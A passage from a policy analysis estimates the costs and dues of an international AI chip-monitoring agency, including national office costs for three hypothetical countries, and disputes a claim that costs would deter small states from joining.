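The UN divides its regular budget mainly according to national income, with adjustments for debt and for low income per person. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent. If an AI agency spent $150 million a year and used the same scale, a least developed country would pay between $1,500 and $15,000. The United States would pay 22 per cent, or $33 million, and China about 20 per cent, or $30 million. Together, the two leading powers would cover more than two-fifths of the cost, so a large share would fall on those who created the risk.

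A budget of $150 million is realistic compared with monitoring budgets in other fields. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and governments add voluntary contributions. The organisation that runs the nuclear test monitoring network spends about $130 million a year, and the OPCW about €80 million. With around 3,000 field checks a year, the IAEA's safeguards cost over €50,000 per check, including laboratories and headquarters staff. At that price, one visit to Country A would cost more than three times its maximum dues, which is another reason to send inspectors there only when there is a specific doubt.

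Monitoring mainly benefits countries other than the one under inspection. The IAEA recognised this by holding down poorer members' safeguards contributions from 1971, though in 2000 its members agreed to phase out the discount. An AI agency could go further and charge by hardware. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, an annual fee of $7.50 per chip would raise the whole $150 million. Country A would pay $120, Country B $15,000 and Country C $375,000. This would give every owner a financial reason to hide chips, although $7.50 is trivial next to a chip's price of about $30,000.

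For a poor country, the dues are the smaller part of the cost. The table estimates what a national office would need each year. It assumes that an official costs $25,000 in Country A, $40,000 in Country B and $60,000 in Country C, including overheads. It also assumes that Countries A and B share a 24-hour duty desk with their neighbours. The rental value assumes that every chip earns $2 an hour all year.

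| | Country A (16 chips) | Country B (2,000 chips) | Country C (50,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | $25,000 (two people, half-time) | $320,000 (8 people) | $1.8 million (30 people) |
| Duty desk | $25,000 | $40,000 | $360,000 |
| Training, travel and equipment | $45,000 | $140,000 | $1.3 million |
| Total | $95,000 | $500,000 | about $3.5 million |
| Rental value of all chips | $280,000 | $35 million | $876 million |
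| Office as a share of that value | 34 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

These are rough guesses, and salaries vary widely. But even if the estimate for Country A is double the true cost, its office would cost at least three times the maximum dues and 30 times the minimum. The office would also cost far more than Country C's relative to the computing power it supervises, because an office needs a minimum number of staff however few chips the country has.

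### Whether cost keeps small countries out

MIRI's Technical Governance Team expects the expense of monitoring to deter small states most. Whether dues would have this effect depends on the formula. If the founding members accounted for only a fifth of the UN scale and raised everyone's share proportionally to fill the gap, each would pay five times as much, and a least developed country could owe $75,000. If they kept the UN's ceiling of 0.01 per cent for least developed countries, such a country would never owe more than $15,000, however few countries joined. The richer founders would cover the difference, at little cost to each.

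The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention also counts against MIRI's claim, at least about joining. Almost every small country is a member and owes annual dues, although many still lack some of the laws the convention requires. Cost seems more likely to leave Country A's office unstaffed than to keep the country out of the agreement.

That problem would cost little to solve. Paying the full $95,000 for each of 100 countries like Country A would cost $9.5 million a year, about 6 per cent of the agency's budget and 3 per cent of what the ozone fund spends. The agency could release each year's payment only after the country's office had answered its test calls and updated its register. Founders that want wide membership should not leave this funding to voluntary donations.

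Country C can easily afford the dues and the office, but it has more to lose than Country A. If the new customer checks drove away 5 per cent of its clients' business, its data centres would lose about $44 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the office. No plausible fund would compensate a rich data centre industry for that. Country C would be more willing to sign if the neighbours competing for the same clients introduced the checks on the same day.
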